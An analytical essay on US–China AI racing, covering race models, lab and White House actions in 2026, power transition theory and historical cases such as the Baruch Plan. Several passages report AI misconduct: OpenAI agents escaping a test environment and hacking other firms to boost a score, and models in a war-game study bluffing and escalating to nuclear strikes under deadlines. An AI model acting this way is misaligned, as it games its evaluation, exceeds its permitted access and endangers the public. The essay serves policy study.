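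If small advantages in AI research start to compound, the race will become more decisive, and precise public rankings of American and Chinese models could then do harm. Rankings also help only if they are accurate, since a leader that does not know it is ahead is not reassured by its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that in 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 Washington learned that the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

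By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Discovering a tenfold lead evidently did not make it slow down. The first atomic bomb is a similar case. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, but it kept its speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although the war with Japan was still going on. The Americans held their first test that July, while some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be very unlikely.

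### Capable laggards and safer technology

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wider gap is always safer at a given level of enmity. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find an exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't deploy the technology unless it catches up. A hostile and fairly capable laggard risks deploying it early, and catching up lowers the shared risk because the laggard no longer has to do this to have a chance.

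In a simplified example, the laggard can deploy a half-understood system with a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it waits, or if neither outcome occurs, the leader wins safely. At an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth 0.7 to the laggard and deploying is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, so it waits. At an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.4 and deploying 0.5, so it deploys. If its chance of winning were only 10 percent, it would wait even at an enmity of 0.6.

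A Chinese developer a few months behind and backed by a hostile government seems more likely to gamble than to give up. A much longer American lead might make gambling hopeless, but as the lead grew, the laggard would pass through a stage where it was desperate and still capable. The leader could instead offer it something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact prevents a race only if the gap lies within a certain range, so a larger lead does not always make a deal easier.

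Stafford and colleagues also show that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. In the example with an enmity of 0.3, if researchers halve the chance of disaster from deployment to 10 percent, gambling becomes worth 0.72 to the laggard, more than waiting. The laggard therefore deploys, and the overall risk rises from zero to 10 percent. This happens when rivals have been holding back because the technology is so dangerous. If they are already using it, making it safer reduces the risk, though perhaps by less than expected.

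*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) quantifies this loss in a model of three companies in one country. The model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when the companies race at full speed, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project example, not a measurement. If safety research became 50 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 51 percent at the old speed. But the companies respond by raising the share of compute they use to make AI more capable from 50 to 78 percent, and the risk falls only to 59 percent. Across the cases Gan examines, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

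### The nearest rival may be American

Gan's model does not include China, but its three companies still race. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent. Each company hopes to win the market by arriving first and counts only its own share of the damage its speed might do.

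The same problem appears in *Racing to the Precipice* once there are more than two teams, because the gap that matters is between the top two. Assume again that dropping all precautions would save ten months. The leading American company is one month ahead of an American rival, with an enmity of 0.2, and six months ahead of a Chinese one, with an enmity of 0.8. If it faced only the Chinese rival, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.75, but the American rival limits it to 0.5. If export controls doubled the lead over China to a year, the Chinese rival would no longer limit the leader's safety level, but the American rival would still hold it to 0.5. A longer national lead would therefore not make the leader more careful, although friendlier or fewer American rivals would.

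One careful company achieves little by itself. If only one of Gan's three companies adopted the slow pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader stops and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are possible.

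That leader does use its lead for safety, and it may use all of it. The firms can sustain this restraint only if they can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its best systems for a while, it can build an advantage before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to maintain. The earlier models gave the opposite result about information because their teams chose a safety level once and could not react. For companies that can react within weeks, openness about unreleased models seems more likely to help.

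### What the companies did in 2026

The two clearest cases of restraint followed alarming discoveries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts both. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

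Holding back a model is a weaker restraint than pausing training, because the developer can still use the model for its own research. By June, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code. The company did not say in either case that it had time to wait because China was months behind.

Companies mention rivals mainly when explaining why they cannot slow down. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety rules as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though OpenAI promises to say so publicly. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause but did not propose to pause alone, arguing that this would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations quotes its conditions: several well-funded laboratories in several countries would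 have to stop together and be able to check on each other.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one laboratory from slowing down. Axios reports a separate obstacle, the fear of losing the frontier to China, which American policymakers share. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting the petition, attributes the pressure to market competition and the two leading companies' need to pay off their debts, rather than to China. A longer lead over China would not reduce those debts.

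The calls then grew more urgent. In early September, Robin Sloan's *Pacing consensus* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. On 12 September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown and warned that within six months, at the earliest, large numbers of AI agents outside human control might seize the internet (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). Altman also supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

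These statements deserve some weight, since they came from the people with the most to lose commercially. But American companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn. Release dates are an imperfect guide to the pace of research inside a company, so some companies may have slowed down without outsiders noticing. The national lead at the time was also a matter of months, and nobody has yet seen how American companies would behave with a lead of two years.

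### Who could spend a national lead

A government could stop the race among its own companies by holding them all to the same pace, and a lead over China would then matter a great deal. In Gan's model, a rule that delays all three companies by twelve months, from 18 months to 30, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Twelve months is the low end of the lead that Anthropic hopes for. The full 69-month pace would require a lead of more than four years, or Chinese cooperation.

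On 29 September, President Trump published a set of safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed it. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day he published the accord, Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

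The audits could still reduce risk by making companies take more care, but in Gan's model they don't change each company's reward for speed. Turning the accord into law would not change this unless the law also covered speed. A rule on speed would have to be drafted carefully, because agreements between rivals to hold back may violate competition law.

The government also tends to treat the lead as something to protect. Rendall and colleagues include the Trump administration among the critics of AI regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors. That argument would be weaker if America were two years ahead, but officials who count every month of lead as a gain could keep making it. An advance commitment would be more convincing, such as a law that slows all American developers once the lead over China reaches a set number of months.

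Gan finds one other way to slow the companies down. If each published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace without a rule requiring it. But Chinese developers could read the discoveries too, so America would give up its lead in methods to stop its own companies from racing. This is close to the exchange in Plan A, except that China would not have to offer anything in return.

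## Whether shifts in power have led to war

Power transition theorists expect the leading state and its challenger to fight when the challenger catches up. If they are right, an American lead that prevents China from catching up should help keep the peace. The historical record gives the theory some support, but it contains few wars between the strongest states, and researchers who count cases differently over the same centuries have reached opposite conclusions.

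### Twenty cases and four wars

Organski and Kugler carried out the first systematic test in *The War Ledger*. They studied the four wars that had great powers on both sides, exceptionally heavy losses and usable figures for national output: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and the two world wars. They measured power by gross national product, the value of everything a country produces in a year. They compared the strongest states, which they called contenders, in pairs over periods of about twenty years. Two states counted as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger one's output.

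| Relation between two contenders | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

War therefore came in half of the cases in which one contender was overtaking another and in none of the others, which is the result people usually quote. The unequal pairs stayed at peace, which counts against balance of power theory. But the six equal pairs in which neither side was overtaking the other also stayed at peace, so the table is better evidence that overtaking leads to war than that parity does.

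There are only twenty cases, and the five pairs that went to war did so in at most four separate wars. Countries that fought in the same world war are hardly independent cases. If five independent wars had been distributed at random among the twenty cases, the chance that all five would be among the ten overtakings would have been about 1.6 percent. With four separate wars the chance would be about 4 percent, and with three about 10 percent.

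China's position on this scale is also unclear. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding change in times of crises* that in 2024 the American economy produced $29.18 trillion and the Chinese economy $18.75 trillion, or 64 percent of the American figure, well short of Organski and Kugler's threshold. Adjusted for China's lower prices, however, Chinese output has exceeded American output since 2017. Depending on the measure, the dangerous period has either not begun or has lasted almost ten years without a war.

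Based on this evidence, chip controls would make war less likely only if they slowed the whole Chinese economy. If China's AI models were a year behind but its manufacturing kept growing, it would still be overtaking the United States.

### Measuring a grievance

Half of the overtakings passed without war, and theorists attribute the difference to whether the rising state was dissatisfied with the existing order. Their standard example is the United States, which overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century but was content with much of the British-led order. Testing this explanation requires a measure of dissatisfaction that does not depend on whether war followed. Some researchers compare a challenger's alliances with those of the dominant state, and others look for unusually fast military build-ups. Neither method is very convincing. A frightened government, for example, also builds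 up its forces. In *Roundtable XII-2*, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) debate a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that criticizes the theory. Patrick Rhamey defends the theory there but concedes that its researchers have not fully resolved how to measure dissatisfaction.

In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Douglas Lemke got more cases by dividing Organski's world pyramid into smaller ones, each with a local dominant state and local challengers. Parity combined with dissatisfaction made war more likely in several regions, though the effect was weaker in Africa. DiCicco and Levy had already counted an early version of this model as real progress in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999). Findings about wars between small neighbours may not apply well to two nuclear powers on opposite sides of an ocean.

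DiCicco and Levy were more critical of theorists' explanations of when these wars begin, who starts them and why. Organski had expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but most of the wars in *The War Ledger* began after the challenger had overtaken its rival. A government trying to judge when it is in danger would want to know which is right.

Chip controls affect both of the theory's conditions for war. They may slow China's rise, which should lower the risk of war, but they probably also make Beijing more dissatisfied with an American-led order, which should raise it. Nobody has a measure good enough to show which effect is larger.

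Rauch pointed out that the dominant state may also be dissatisfied, and he and his colleagues think this is already happening. They describe the United States as increasingly revisionist, while China and other rising powers often defend institutions such as the United Nations. If they are right, Washington has less reason to assume that it would use an AI lead to protect the existing order against a challenger.

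### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Most people know the theory through Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. His book *Destined for War* (2017) lists sixteen rivalries over the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counts twelve that ended in war. He calls the danger Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

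Allison's 75 percent rate of war depends on which rivalries he counted. Peaceful shifts in power are easier to miss than wars. If he overlooked ten of them, including them would lower the rate to 46 percent.

Critics also dispute the cases. In Washington Monthly (2016), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow and the classicist Daniel Tompkins object to Allison counting Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a case of a rising power threatening to displace the leader. They estimate that Japan's economy was one eleventh the size of America's. Other estimates are higher, but none is close to parity. They add that Thucydides never called the Peloponnesian War inevitable. In their translation, he wrote only that Sparta felt pressed to fight, which leaves room for a choice.

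Some power transition theorists are just as unhappy with Allison. In the debate over Chan's book, Tadeusz Kugler accuses Allison of rebranding almost seventy years of their research, and worries that critics who treat the research and Allison's slogan together will discredit both. His complaint seems fair, since Organski and Jacek Kugler at least set out rules for choosing their cases.

Both bodies of work rest on narrower evidence than their general claims suggest. In *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Xinru Ma and David Kang reviewed articles in leading journals and found that the rivalry between Britain and Germany was the most studied case. None of the articles examined an East Asian case from before the late nineteenth century. Nearly all the evidence comes from Europe after the 1820s, which had several powers of similar size.

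Ma and Kang's point means that anyone who predicts Beijing's reaction to chip controls from the years before 1914 is relying on a pattern that researchers have hardly tested in China's own region, though it doesn't show that China will behave differently from imperial Germany. Chan adds that predicting war could help cause it, if leaders who expect a power transition to end in war begin to treat each other as enemies. Chan finds the evidence that China wants to overturn the existing order inconclusive and, in Ja Ian Chong's summary, expects it to lash out only when pushed. On that view, the controls could create the hostility that their supporters cite to justify them.

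### What leaders were fighting for

Lebow and Valentino (2009) challenge the theory in *Lost in transition*. They find that power transitions are rare, seldom result from different rates of economic growth, and have mostly been peaceful. Transitions more often result from wars than cause them. This is hard to rule out using *The War Ledger*, because its periods are twenty years long and a war could have come before or after an overtaking in the same period.

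Lebow's later data cover 94 wars since 1648 with a great or rising power on each side. He classified the states as dominant, great, declining, rising or other, and asked what historians thought each war was about. According to Washington Monthly, none was a power transition war. Rising and dominant powers were the most violent kinds of state, but they rarely fought each other except as members of larger coalitions. They preferred to attack weaker states, as the United States did with Spain in 1898.

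Lebow and Tompkins blame most of the nine largest wars on miscalculation. In 1914 Austria-Hungary and Germany wrongly expected Russia to stay out of a war with Serbia, then France to stay neutral if Russia came in, and then Britain not to help France.

The count of zero is less decisive than it sounds because it depends on how the article classifies imperial Germany. The article's examples of rising powers are Sweden, Prussia, Russia, Japan and the United States. It treats Germany as an established power that wanted to dominate Europe, which excludes the First World War, the theory's best-known case. Copeland instead attributes that war to Germany's fear of a growing Russia. Motives are much harder to code than economic output, and a war can have several.

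If Lebow is broadly right, a crisis over Taiwan that each government expected to stay small would be a more likely route to war than chip controls that made China a few percent poorer by 2030. He and Tompkins also think states fight over standing and self-respect more than over security. If so, the public justification for a chip control could do as much harm as the control itself. A rule that Washington presents as keeping dangerous technology out of weapons would cause less anger than the same rule presented as keeping China second.

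### When a rise stalls

*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley 2023) gives the clearest warning about chip controls. Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues that a country growing quickly under the existing order has little reason to disrupt it. Over the past 150 years, he says, the dangerous countries have been rising powers whose booms had slowed but not yet stopped. Years of growth had given them the means to challenge others, and the slowdown gave them a reason to do so while they still could.

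Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* finds that past powers whose economies slowed became more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad as they tried to revive growth. His examples include American expansion in the late nineteenth century, the outbreak of the Second World War, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. He thinks China has already begun to follow this pattern, since its growth rate had halved within a decade. He attributes that slowdown to debt, ageing, resource depletion and foreign protectionism. Beckley's *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023) makes the same case for a wider audience.

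This comes closer than anything in Organski to the situation in Anthropic's favourable scenario, where China is still strong but falling behind. Chinese leaders may hope that their national AI programme will restore growth. Controls that seemed to end that hope would hurt more than their immediate effect on output suggests. By the same reasoning, controls that slowed only the best models and did not affect the factories would be much less provocative.

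However, Beckley studies aggression in general, and his examples mostly involve attacks on weaker countries. The United States fought Spain, and Russia invaded Ukraine, but neither attacked the leading power of its day. A stalled China might therefore attack a neighbour first, which could still draw in the United States if that neighbour were Taiwan or the Philippines.

Japan attacked the leading power in 1941. Lebow and Tompkins attribute the attack to an American embargo on oil and scrap metal, and to Japan's hope that a successful blow at Pearl Harbor would make Washington give it a free hand in the Pacific. The case is a problem for the view that a wide gap in power keeps the peace. Japan had far less industrial capacity than the United States, but its leaders attacked anyway because they could not accept the consequences of the embargo.

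Chip controls resemble that embargo only in part. Japan was burning oil it could not replace, so each month of waiting made its navy weaker. A chip China bought last year still works, and China can make some of its own. Japan could also hope to capture oil fields in Southeast Asia, whereas Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines and materials and might not survive an invasion in working order. The comparison would become much closer if AI systems began improving themselves rapidly, because a shortage of new chips would then set China further back every month.

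Trade might restrain both sides. A commentator at Tufts University notes that the United States and China depend on each other economically far more than most of the pairs of powers Allison studied did, so each can harm the other through commerce without using weapons. But controls on technology trade weaken this restraint, and the commentator and his colleagues think trade and technology disputes have already done so.

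### What survives nuclear weapons

None of the four wars in *The War Ledger* began between states that both had nuclear weapons. Organski and Kugler still considered their theory relevant. They concluded that nuclear arsenals had not changed the underlying structure of power, and that governments in nuclear confrontations had not behaved as deterrence theory predicted.

The Cold War cannot settle whether shifts in power lead to war, because several theories predict that the United States and the Soviet Union would stay at peace. By most estimates the Soviet economy stayed well below 80 percent of the size of the American one, so power transition theory predicts peace even without nuclear weapons. Deterrence theory also predicts peace. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, thought a world with two great powers was stable in itself, which would be a third explanation.

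The end of the Cold War is more useful for judging an AI lead, because the gap between two nuclear powers widened. The Soviet Union lost its allies and then its own republics, but did not fight the United States to stop it. He and colleagues treat this as the most recent large power shift among great powers and as a reason to hope that the next one will also be peaceful. However, it is only one case, and Moscow did not have to fear for its nuclear arsenal.

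T. V. Paul, one of the four authors, has written widely on peaceful change between great powers. He and colleagues give three main reasons why present conditions favour it:

- Nuclear deterrence makes a direct war between great powers suicidal.
- Modern weapons favour the defender, so nobody can expect the quick victory that generals promised before both world wars.
- Smaller and middle-sized countries now have more freedom to refuse to take sides, and they are reluctant to join the rigid alliances of earlier periods.

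They expect a back-and-forth rivalry, with sanctions, export controls, sabotage and proxy wars. They do not rule out a war over Taiwan, but they think both governments would keep it from growing into a war for world leadership.

The second reason needs some care. He and colleagues themselves observe that many people before 1914 believed new technology favoured whoever struck first. It actually favoured the defender, and the mistake helped to start the First World War. If leaders come to believe that AI favours the attacker, they could make the same mistake.

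He and his colleagues make one important exception to their optimism, for a "foolproof offensive capability" that only one great power or coalition has. They consider this unlikely in the near future because advanced technology spreads quickly. The short lag between American and Chinese models in 2026 supports this view. But a decisive strategic advantage is such a capability, so their argument is least reassuring in scenarios where America's lead is largest.

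Nuclear weapons do the most damage to the theory's prediction that a confident challenger will deliberately start an all-out war. A weaker version looks more durable. In this version, two nuclear powers quarrel more often over rules, technology and third countries as the gap in power closes, and each quarrel brings some risk of escalation. He and colleagues add that newer doctrines of limited nuclear use, and technology with both civilian and military uses, could weaken the stability that deterrence used to provide.

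### AI models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated crises by having three AI models act as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Payne based the states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

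On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two could differ, so the models could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. On some turns, the simulation imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and revealed this only to the side that had made the move. More aggressive moves tended to gain territory, and a large enough gain won the game.

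The scenarios included power transitions as well as disputes over alliances, resources and the survival of a regime. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline, which made a large difference, as the table shows. The table's win rates exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
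|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained while it had time, and lost. When it faced certain defeat by a fixed turn, it escalated sharply against opponents that had learned to expect restraint. States launched all-out nuclear attacks three times, but only Gemini chose to do so, once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and the accident rule turned each into an all-out attack. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

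Payne reports strong support for power transition theory. Models in the rising role escalated faster, and models in the declining role expressed concern that every rival in the world was watching. In every power transition game, Payne found reasoning about a closing window of opportunity and acting before the balance shifted.

That last result is much weaker than it looks, because the instructions supplied some of the reasoning. In one game, for example, Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

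A more serious problem is that these models were trained on human text that includes much writing about Thucydides, rising powers and declining hegemons. A model playing a declining hegemon may reason as the theory predicts only because the theory was in its training text. To confirm the theory, researchers need evidence about what governments do that comes from outside the theory's own literature, which more games with the same models would not provide.

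Payne answers part of this objection by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently under the same historical framing, so the framing can't have dictated their choices. This is a good answer to the charge that the Cold War setting fixed the results, but it also counts against the theory, because the same shift in power led to different behaviour depending on which model was playing. In the open-ended power transition games, Claude exploited every opening, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost all three games.

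The set-up also leaves out much of what restrains real leaders, such as having family in the target cities or generals who might refuse an order. Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested. The results are more useful as a warning to governments that might consult AI systems in a crisis. A model that advises patience in an ordinary test may advise a nuclear strike when told that time is running out, and an approaching decisive advantage creates that kind of deadline.

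Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which national security experts and AI models handled the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario's wording easily swayed them.

In the AI Futures Project's war games about AI races, the players for America and China quite often agreed to shut AI down. Payne's models never made that kind of concession. The rules probably explain part of the difference. Payne's models were competing for territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. When the AI Futures Project's players agreed, an escaped AI was usually threatening both countries. That shared danger seems to have influenced them more than the size of either side's lead.

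## Whether leading states have imposed rules on their rivals

Anthropic expects that a commanding lead would let democracies write the rules for AI, and Aschenbrenner expects America to use such a lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. Leading states have tried before to impose rules on other technologies and trades. They often got allies and weaker countries to accept their rules, usually at some expense to themselves, but rarely got a rival great power to accept a rule it disliked.

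| Case | Size of the lead | Rule sought | Who paid | Who complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The only atomic bombs, for four years | International control of dangerous atomic work | Moscow would have paid first, Washington last | Nobody |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Two superpowers near parity, far ahead of most others | No new nuclear powers | States that gave up the option of a bomb; the superpowers for enforcement | Nearly all non-nuclear states |
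| Slave trade, 1807–67 | The strongest navy and half of the trade itself | An end to the Atlantic slave trade | Britain | Portugal, Spain and Brazil under pressure; France and the United States on their own terms |
| Basel accord, 1988 | Control of New York and London, though the biggest banks were Japanese | Minimum capital for banks | Mainly Japanese banks | Japan and other rich countries, then most of the world |

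### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, and for most of that time the arsenal was small. A Department of Energy table lists 9 bombs in 1946, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 11, 110 and 235 for the same years.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Washington tried to use its nuclear lead to set international rules. In March 1946, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that none of them would be at a great disadvantage if the arrangement broke down.

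Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it harsher by adding swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which the Soviets could not veto. Moscow would begin by opening its atomic resources to a survey, while America would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that the plan made them give up both before America decided whether to continue.

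The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. An official Department of Energy history calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

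America's monopoly on nuclear weapons made agreement on controlling them harder. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while America could use its bombs to coerce others. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from his files showing that he later approved a call for permanent inspections, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

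The atomic lead made compromise seem unnecessary in Washington. Two senior science officials had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but many policymakers expected the monopoly to last much longer. A popular wartime joke held that the Russians couldn't even make a suitcase in which to deliver an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked good uranium.

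Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to the Soviet state's existence. They are more pessimistic than the LessWrong review of *AI 2040*. They also warn against relying too much on a single case. AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and private companies build it. Additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less opposed than in 1946.

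Supporters of an American AI lead could argue that a few dozen bombs did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage and that a bigger lead might have worked. They may be right, but the lead Anthropic hopes for, 12 to 24 months, is shorter than the American nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union used that period to catch up.

### The treaty that Washington and Moscow wrote together

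By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was approaching nuclear parity with the United States, and the two had begun to cooperate on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Their Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers and committed them to work towards disarmament. All other members had to forgo nuclear weapons but could have peaceful nuclear technology.

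Hunt, in *The Nuclear Club*, quotes Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Johnson, on the American and Soviet governments' shared interest in halting "the potential diffusion of power at its most important point". Moscow particularly wanted to restrain Germany and isolate China. Many weaker countries also had reasons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would keep the bomb from their neighbours. Others resented it: India's delegate said in 1967 that his government could not tolerate "an atomic apartheid" in economic development, and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, accused the superpowers of a new type of colonialism. Fifty-five countries signed on the first day. By Hunt's count, the number of nuclear-armed states outside the official five has since grown by only four.

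Coe and Vaynman (2015) explain this success as the work of a cartel. The superpowers had to collude to force some states to comply, and they could do so only because most states complied voluntarily. In a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Nuti gives more weight to parity and mutual vulnerability as reasons for the superpowers to work together. They went well beyond the text of the treaty by sharing intelligence and coordinating nuclear export rules. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* reports that they backed each other so often that other countries complained of "superpower collusion".

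Bell (2023) gives more credit to the United States, arguing that its military, economic and civilian nuclear strength let it change other governments' incentives, and that political consensus at home made its promises credible. The two explanations are compatible, because American power influenced countries that depended on American protection or trade, while Moscow cooperated because it wanted the same result.

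The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not disarm either superpower. Both accepted limits on their own forces, beginning with the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, but these limits applied to both sides and came at a time of rough parity. America left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, when it no longer had an equal. China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 and then joined as a recognised nuclear power, so the treaty did not require it to give up its nuclear weapons.

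The closest AI equivalent to the nuclear regime would be an agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep the most dangerous systems from everyone else. Both might want that even if neither would limit its own research. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power competition is now eroding the nuclear regime, which suggests that an all-out AI race would put even this modest agreement at risk.

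### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

In 1807 Britain banned its subjects from trading in slaves, then spent sixty years trying to make everyone else stop. It had the world's strongest navy and also the most to lose, since British ships had carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar with slave labour.

Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* estimates that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. (The items the paper lists add up to 1.95 percent.) Patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percent of national income. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, such as the slave trade and exports to the West Indies. The same share of America's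 2024 economy would be about $520 billion a year, including about $15 billion for enforcement.

A state can lose far more by obeying a rule that its competitors ignore than it spends on policing that rule. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 percent. If America held its AI companies to a rule that Chinese companies ignored, its main loss would likewise be the products and research it went without, and its lead would shrink.

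How countries responded to British pressure depended largely on their strength. In 1839 Britain began searching Portuguese ships without permission, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its ban on the slave trade. France was strong enough to object. It had agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but French public anger at the British navy forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848 for its own reasons.

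Britain also backed down twice when the United States protested, first over checking ships that flew the American flag and then over searches near Cuba. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, during its Civil War. Until then, slave traders could often escape the British by hoisting an American flag. One powerful country outside the rules was enough to keep the slave trade going, and an AI developer could similarly move to a country that refused to join.

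Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade. A newer study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, as summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that naval patrols reduced the trade only modestly, although they took up more than 14 percent of the fleet at their peak and freed about 150,000 people. Brazil's law of 1850, which British pressure had helped to bring about, had a much larger effect. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, emphasises treaties and the courts that enforced them. On all of these accounts, Britain needed other governments to enforce the rule themselves.

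Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's persistence against the slave trade mainly by its domestic politics. Protestants outside the established church made up about a fifth of voters after 1832 and often held the balance between the parties. They saw slavery as part of a wider corruption for which God would punish England. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that a country will pay this much for a moral cause abroad only when it is part of a reform movement at home. AI safety would also protect the country that paid for it, so it may need less political support. Still, an American government would find it hard to keep paying for decades unless many voters wanted AI regulated in America too.

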